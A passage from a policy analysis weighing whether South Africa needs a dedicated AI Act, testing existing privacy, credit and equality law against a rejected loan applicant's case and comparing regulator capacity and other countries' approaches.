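The department can issue guidelines while Parliament works on a Bill, so MPs need not choose between the two. An Act would come too late to help somebody whom a biased system turns down in 2027, while guidelines could at least influence careful companies sooner. But the policy has also been slow. If Cabinet considers the redraft in March 2027, 31 months will have passed since the framework, and the public will still have to comment on the redraft.

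Olorunju acknowledged that waiting had let South Africa watch how other countries regulate AI, TechCentral reported. But she warned that if the country waits too long, it may end up with "copy-and-paste" laws that ignore local conditions. That risk would be greatest if a scandal forced Parliament to legislate in a hurry.

### Keeping an Act up to date

Parliament can write the lasting duties into an Act and let a minister or regulator fill in the details through regulations, which are binding but easier to change. The Act might require anyone who uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people to test it and explain the results. Regulations would list those uses and set the tests. When a new kind of system appeared, such as AI agents, the regulator could add it without a new Act.

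*Prepare for AI*, an opinion piece published by the University of Johannesburg, favours a similar approach. It argues that regulation should not wait and quotes the researcher Matt Sheehan's advice, drawn from Chinese regulators, to be "targeted and iterative". In an Act, that could mean starting with a few high-risk uses and reviewing the list every two years.

But the more Parliament leaves to regulations, the more power it gives the executive, and the committee has had trouble finding out what the department is doing. MPs could require the minister to show them draft regulations and explain the supporting evidence before the regulations take effect. This would slow each change a little, but changing regulations would still be faster than amending the Act.

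### Whether the state could enforce it

The hardest objection to answer is that the government lacks the capacity to enforce an Act. Malatsi admitted in May that it lacked the capability to lead AI policy, and checking a company's software is harder than checking a reference list. If Parliament passed an Act with dozens of duties and no skilled inspectors, careless companies would soon learn that they could ignore it, and only honest ones would spend money on complying.

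Olorunju advises starting with what the country can implement, which suggests a much smaller Act than the first draft's seven new bodies would have needed. It could begin with three or four uses of AI, such as lending and hiring, and make companies pay for tests and keep records. A regulator could then investigate complaints and a sample of companies instead of approving every system in advance.

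It would make sense for an existing regulator to lead on AI. Michalsons expected the Information Regulator to be the main point of contact between the bodies that deal with AI, because AI and personal information are closely linked. An Act could make it the lead regulator and require the other bodies to share information with it.

Even this would cost money, because the Information Regulator would need people who can examine a model and tell whether a company's bias test is any good, and private firms pay such people well. MPs could ask for an estimate of the staff and budget needed before they vote on a Bill, and bring its duties into force only as fast as the regulator can hire.

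## What the evidence says about policy versus an Act

A dedicated AI Act is worth passing only if it would protect people better than existing laws do. Lending is a hard test of whether it would, because South Africa already regulates lenders more closely than it regulates landlords or most other users of AI.

### A refused loan under existing law

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, and the lender's software rejects her application before any employee has seen it. She suspects the software scored her lower because of where she lives.

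She can start with section 71 of Acts Online's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), which forbids decisions that substantially affect people and rest solely on automated profiling, including profiling of their creditworthiness. The lender may still automate a decision about a contract if it grants the applicant's request, which it has not done here, or if it takes "appropriate measures" to protect her. Those measures must include letting her make representations about the refusal and telling her enough about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so. A law or code of conduct with its own safeguards can replace these measures. The section doesn't oblige the lender to change its decision or have a person reconsider it.

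Because of the word "solely", lenders can avoid the rule the same way employers can, by having an employee approve the software's decision. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, compares this with European guidelines, under which a human reviewer counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau Schufa, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. South African courts could adopt that reasoning but are not required to.

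It is also unsettled whether section 71 is a ban or only a right to object. A ban would require the lender to have its safeguards ready before it starts using the software, while a right to object would let it wait until an applicant complains. She may never complain if nobody told her that software made the decision. Novazi prefers to read the section as a ban, which better fits the statute's words, "may not be subject to".

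The National Credit Act helps her whether a person or a program refused the loan. Under section 62 of Acts Online's *National Credit Act, 2005* (2005), she can ask for the "dominant reason" in writing. If the lender relied on a bad report from a credit bureau, it must give her the bureau's name and contact details, so that she can check the report for mistakes. But the section does not set out how detailed the reason must be, so a true answer such as "Your credit score was too low" may be of no use to her.

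Section 61 of the same Act forbids lenders from discriminating unfairly, directly or indirectly, on grounds such as race and sex. She can take a case to an equality court herself or complain to the National Credit Regulator, which must refer the complaint to that court if it appears valid. She should first ask the lender for its reasons. According to the text on Acts Online, a court may infer discrimination if the lender ignored her request without reasonable cause and could have known that she was historically disadvantaged.

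The equality court applies the Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000. Once the complainant has made a basic case, the lender must prove that it did not discriminate or that the discrimination was fair. The court can award damages and order an audit of the lender's practices.

That basic case is hard to make. Her address is not a prohibited ground, but apartheid governments decided where people could live by race, so a model that penalises certain suburbs may penalise black applicants without using race. To show this, she needs the results of many other applications, which the lender holds. She could request records under the access-to-information law, which also covers private companies when someone needs a record to protect a right. The lender might object that the records contain trade secrets, and it will have no bias test results to give her if it never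 tested its software for bias.

| Law | What she can demand | Where it stops | What an Act could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law, section 71 | The "underlying logic" and a chance to respond | It may not apply if an employee signs off | The same rights whenever software shapes the decision, and a review by a person |
| National Credit Act, section 62 | The dominant reason, in writing | A low score may count as a reason | The main factors behind the score |
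| National Credit Act, section 61, and the equality law | A hearing in an equality court | She needs evidence about other applicants | Bias tests that the lender must run and keep |

A rejected loan applicant already has considerable legal protection, so an AI Act would add less to lending than its supporters might hope. It would add more for a tenant rejected by a landlord's software. The tenant can use section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act and the equality law, but the National Credit Act's right to reasons does not cover rental applications.

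Michalsons, the law firm, expected no standalone AI Act and listed other statutes that the government could strengthen instead. Several already reach some uses of AI:

- The Consumer Protection Act can make producers and sellers pay for harm from defective goods, including software, without proof of negligence.
- The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act can release a person from a contract made with an automated system after a material error, if the system gave no chance to correct it.
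- The Cybercrimes Act makes it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, even if the image is simulated.

The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, which is not on the firm's list, covers decisions by the state. If a government department used software to refuse someone a permit, that person could demand written reasons and ask a court to review the refusal.

Most of these laws help people after harm has happened. Companies must assess privacy risks before handling personal information, but that is different from checking whether a model treats black and white applicants alike. A duty to run that check in advance is the main thing existing law lacks.

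Parliament could add a right to an explanation without a dedicated Act. Novazi recommends amending the privacy law to include this right explicitly, along with independent audits. The Information Regulator, which enforces that law, is already working on changes. In its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026), chairperson Pansy Tlakula wrote that reforms must deal with AI and big data. The Regulator plans to send its proposed amendments to the minister between January and March 2027, when the redraft is due to reach Cabinet. It had the same goal for the previous year, so this timetable may slip too.

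A consumer organisation could test the current protection by helping a few hundred refused applicants send requests under sections 62 and 71 to a dozen lenders, then publishing the answers. If most applicants learned enough to contest the decision, lending would be a poor reason to pass an AI Act. Lending would be a good reason if most received form letters, or if lenders replied that section 71 did not apply because an employee had clicked a button. A court ruling on the word "solely" in section 71 would settle, for every sector, whether that click is enough to avoid the section.

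### The "reasoning governance gap"

In her July speech, Sangoni Diko argued that current laws barely cover how an AI system gets from its data to a decision. She called this the "reasoning governance gap", Mzekandaba reported, and said the parliamentary committee had identified it in some existing legislation.

She is mostly wrong about lending. Under section 61(5) of the National Credit Act, a lender may choose its own scoring model only if the statistical analysis behind it does not sort people by a prohibited ground such as race. This rule, which dates from 2005, governs how the model itself works. Section 71 of the privacy law, which refers to "underlying logic", also concerns what happens between the data and the decision.

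She is closer to the truth outside lending, where section 61(5) does not apply, and even section 71 is vague. Novazi distinguishes explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it made a particular decision. A lender might give the first kind of explanation by listing the 40 factors its model considers, but the woman in the example would still not know that she was refused the loan because of her suburb. In a case about another credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a formula is not enough.

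Some models also combine so many variables that their developers cannot state the reasons for a decision in a sentence. A law that ordered them to do so might produce plausible explanations instead of accurate ones. Testing the model from outside is easier. An inspector could resubmit the woman's application with only the suburb changed, then do the same for thousands of other applicants. If the decisions changed, the inspector would have evidence that the address mattered, without having to read the model's "reasoning".

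So the gap exists but is narrower than she suggested, and rules about testing would fill it better than rules about reasoning. The committee could settle the point by publishing a list of the statutes it examined and the cases it thinks none of them covers.

### Whether South African regulators can enforce AI rules

The Information Regulator enforces section 71 and is the most likely lead regulator for AI. It can investigate complaints, issue binding enforcement notices and impose fines of up to R10 million, according to Acts Online's *Information Regulator Escalates Formal Enforcement Under POPIA and PAIA* (2026). It can also summon witnesses, search premises and assess a company on its own initiative.

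The Regulator has much less money and staff than those powers suggest. Its 2024/25 budget of R110.8 million, including R81.5 million for salaries, had to cover access to information as well as privacy. Michalsons put its staff at about 100 in 2025. Tlakula said the Regulator cannot match private-sector salaries and has become a "training ground", where people learn data privacy before companies hire them away. The divisions with high turnover include privacy and technology, which an AI law would need most.

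In its plan the Information Regulator is frank about the results. Among its weaknesses it lists low morale, a shortage of technology staff, and too little capacity to keep up with technological change. It has no automated system for managing cases. It also lowered several of its targets:

| Work finished on time | Result in 2024/25 | Estimate for 2025/26 | Target for 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex privacy complaints | 66% | 60% | 50% |
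| Simple privacy complaints | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Findings of its Enforcement Committee | 100% | 60% | 40% |

These targets may be set low partly because public bodies look bad when they miss one. The Regulator had improved on complex complaints for two years before 2025, and it aims to finish 80% of them on time by 2028/29. But a complaint about a lender's software would almost certainly be complex, and the Regulator now expects to finish only half of complex complaints on time.

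The Information Regulator already has plenty of other work. It received more than 3,800 complaints about direct marketing, according to Michalsons. Companies and public bodies reported 1,727 security breaches to it in 2024/25, and its *2025/2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) projected 2,500 for the following year. In March it had only 10 complaint investigations and 35 assessments under way, according to Lifestyle and Tech's *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends* (2026). Some of these involved banks. In April it was also short of two members, one full-time and one part-time, according to the South African Government's *Parliament shortlists candidates for vacancies at Information Regulator*.

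The Information Regulator's largest fines have been hard to collect. It fined the justice department R5 million in July 2023, according to the date in its *Media Statements*, and that case was still in court more than three years later. It fined the education department the same amount in a dispute over printing school-leaving results in newspapers. The High Court sided with the department and awarded it costs, and the Regulator is trying to appeal. Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* reported the status of both cases in September 2026.

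Both fines were against the government, which may resist in court for longer than a company worried about its reputation. Michalsons' *Information Regulator* reports that the Regulator also issued an enforcement notice and an infringement notice against a large lender, First National Bank, though it is unclear whether automated decisions were involved.

Other regulators could share the work. The Reserve Bank already examines the models that large banks use to estimate credit risk, so it has people who understand them. But it checks whether the bank is likely to get its money back, and a model can predict defaults well and still treat some applicants unfairly.

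Opponents of an Act can fairly cite these figures, because a regulator that struggles with one statute will not manage two without more money. But the sector-based approach depends on the same regulators and needs AI specialists in health, transport and education as well. The figures support a small set of rules that are easy to check. If lenders had to run a standard bias test every year and file the result, an inspector could compare 50 lenders in the time a full investigation of one now takes.

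Before Parliament votes, the Regulator could find out what enforcement costs by using its existing powers to assess five lenders' automated decisions, then publishing the hours, the cost and the findings. It must also by law examine proposed laws and policies that affect personal information, and it plans nine reports on them in 2026/27. The committee could ask for one on the AI Act, with an estimate of the staff it would need.

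### What other countries' choices have produced

Sangoni Diko's figure of 33 out of 178 countries with AI legislation matches the one in *AI legislation*, a survey by the consumer technology website Comparitech. Data Centre Review reported on the survey in March in *UK trails Europe in global AI legislation ranking* (2026).

She quoted the number correctly but simplified what it measures. It is the number of countries bound by "comprehensive" AI legislation. It includes all 27 EU members, which share one law, so it represents about seven separate decisions to legislate. The non-EU countries include South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, China and El Salvador. China's rules mostly concern generative AI and synthetic content, so "comprehensive" overstates their scope.

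She also left out the survey's finding that 47 more countries were working on national AI laws. If none of them already had one, 80 of the 178 countries, or 45%, had legislated or were trying to. South Africa is in the majority for now, but that majority may not last.

Comparitech mostly ignored amendments to older laws, so a country that had updated its privacy and credit laws would appear to have done nothing. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts laws instead of countries, and covers only the G20 group of large economies. Our World in Data sensibly cautions that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. Neither count can show whether South Africa needs an Act.

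The experience of particular countries is more useful, though most of it is very recent.

**Kenya** introduced its AI Bill in the Senate on 19 February 2026. It would apply to providers, deployers and users of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, including design requirements was introduced to Senate* lists it as under deliberation. **Nigeria's** proposed law, which includes licences and yearly impact assessments, was still a Bill in April 2026, and its progress since then is uncertain. South African MPs could borrow from both drafts, but neither yet provides evidence of what happens when an African government enforces such a law.

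South Korea has gone furthest among the countries with a lighter kind of Act. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act covers "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loan decisions. According to Comparitech, employers must give notice before using AI in hiring, and the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. The largest fines are only a little over $20,000, while South Africa's Information Regulator can already impose fines many times larger. The South Korean government also promised companies at least a year's grace before fining them. Until then, companies have binding duties that carry no fine, but the ministry's power to suspend dangerous services already gives the Act more force than guidelines.

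The **European Union's** AI Act is much stricter, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, followed in August 2025. Most of the rest, including duties for credit scoring, was due in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses like credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into products. Under that proposal, the credit-scoring rules would take effect more than three years after the Act became law.

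Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, even if an employee made the final choice. South African law lacks this right, which would close the loophole in section 71. The right takes up only one article in the EU's text, and Parliament could add it to the privacy law.

| Place | Position | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
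| Kenya | Bill in the Senate since February 2026 | None |
| Nigeria | Bill in April 2026, later position uncertain | None |
| South Korea | Act in force since January 2026 | Under a year, with a grace period on fines |
| European Union | Act in force by stages since February 2025 | Little on lending, whose rules may start only in December 2027 |
| Australia | No AI Act, existing laws under review | No direct comparison with an Act |

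Australia's government considered laws specific to AI but chose to update existing ones instead, according to the University of Zurich. Australia imports most of its AI systems and wants its rules to work alongside those of other countries, reasons that would be familiar to South African officials. Like South Africa, it now has to update its laws.

Vietnam's first law to cover AI took effect at the start of 2026, and a second law replaced its AI provisions on 1 March. This supports Dumisani Sondlo's worry that lawmakers who don't yet understand AI will write the wrong rules. It also shows that a legislature can correct them quickly, although Vietnam's one-party assembly faces far less opposition than South Africa's Parliament. Elsewhere, the usual problem has been passing a law at all. Canada's AI Bill of 2022 died in 2025, and Brazil's passed the Senate in December 2024 but was still waiting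 for a vote in the lower house when Comparitech wrote.

None of this shows that an AI Act reduces harm. Comparitech's scores, which put Denmark, France and Greece first, measure the text of a law and give no points for enforcement. The evidence does show that much work remains after an Act passes, since even the EU, with far more staff and money than South Africa, has struggled to meet its deadlines.

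Better evidence should exist within two years. South Korea will be able to report how many companies it ordered to change a system, and researchers could compare loan refusals there before and after the grace period. Greece may provide evidence sooner, because it has required employers since 2022 to tell job applicants when AI influences a decision. That duty would be worth copying if applicants have used the notice to challenge decisions, but if hardly any have, South African MPs should focus on testing and inspection.

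### What waiting costs

Withdrawing the first draft will have delayed the policy by about a year if the department publishes the redraft in April 2027. Binding rules could be delayed longer. The original plan scheduled rules for high-risk AI for 2026/27, the year after the policy. Cabinet can no longer give final approval before 2027/28, so if the rules still follow a year later, they would arrive in 2028/29.

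The woman who wants a loan has the same rights today as she would have had if Cabinet had adopted the first draft on time, because a policy does not bind lenders. She loses only if the delay also holds up the rules that were supposed to follow. Her loss would be greater if those rules would have been binding, and close to nothing if they would have been guidelines her lender planned to ignore.

Sangoni Diko argued that investors and entrepreneurs won't have confidence without a governance framework. That is plausible, but the available evidence doesn't show that the delay has driven investment away. On 29 July, the day van Rooyen reported the government's change of approach, TechCentral ran the headline "South African IT spending surging as AI boom lands locally". The headline is weak evidence either way, because spending can rise even while uncertainty deters particular projects.

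Companies do face some uncertainty. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists questions that even the withdrawn draft left for later, such as how a developer and its customer would share responsibility, whether they could contract out of liability, and what penalties would apply. A lender that buys scoring software now may have to replace it in 2028. The law firm advised companies to keep investing in good governance, guided by existing law and international practice. Banks with European customers can do that fairly easily, but a small South African developer may not be able to afford to prepare for rules that might never come.

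DLA Piper also thought the first draft would have disappointed AI developers, because it treated AI mostly as something to govern and offered little support for building it. If the redraft fixes that, some of the year will have been useful.

Government bodies are already using or considering AI without a policy. The communications department's staff used ChatGPT on the first draft, and the Information Regulator is considering AI to work more efficiently and produce educational material. Citizens can challenge many official decisions under administrative law, but the first draft's stricter standard of explanation for the public sector is on hold, along with its rules for buying AI. This is probably the clearest drawback of the delay, and the government could reduce it now by requiring testing and human review in its contracts.

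The best-documented case of harm from this period concerns Grok, the AI model on the social network X. At the beginning of 2026, users prompted it to post undignified fake images of real people, which Tlakula described as an egregious violation of their privacy and dignity. The images appeared before the policy's first draft, and a policy could not have stopped them. An Act might have helped if it had forced X to block such prompts, but a South African regulator would have had to enforce it against a foreign company. The law on sharing intimate images already applied to some of the people who spread them.

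The rise in reported security breaches is also weak evidence that having no AI policy causes harm. Breaches can happen without AI, and reports may have risen because companies have become more honest about them.

The one clear benefit of waiting is that South Africa can learn from other countries' first results. But it will learn little about AI harms at home, because nobody appears to be counting them. The Information Regulator could start by marking every complaint that involves an automated decision, though it would have to do this by hand until it gets a case management system. Departments could publish a register of the AI systems they use to make decisions about people. A survey could ask companies which AI projects they postponed or cancelled, and whether the lack of rules was the reason. With a year of those figures, MPs could judge whether to wait for the policy or start drafting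 a Bill.
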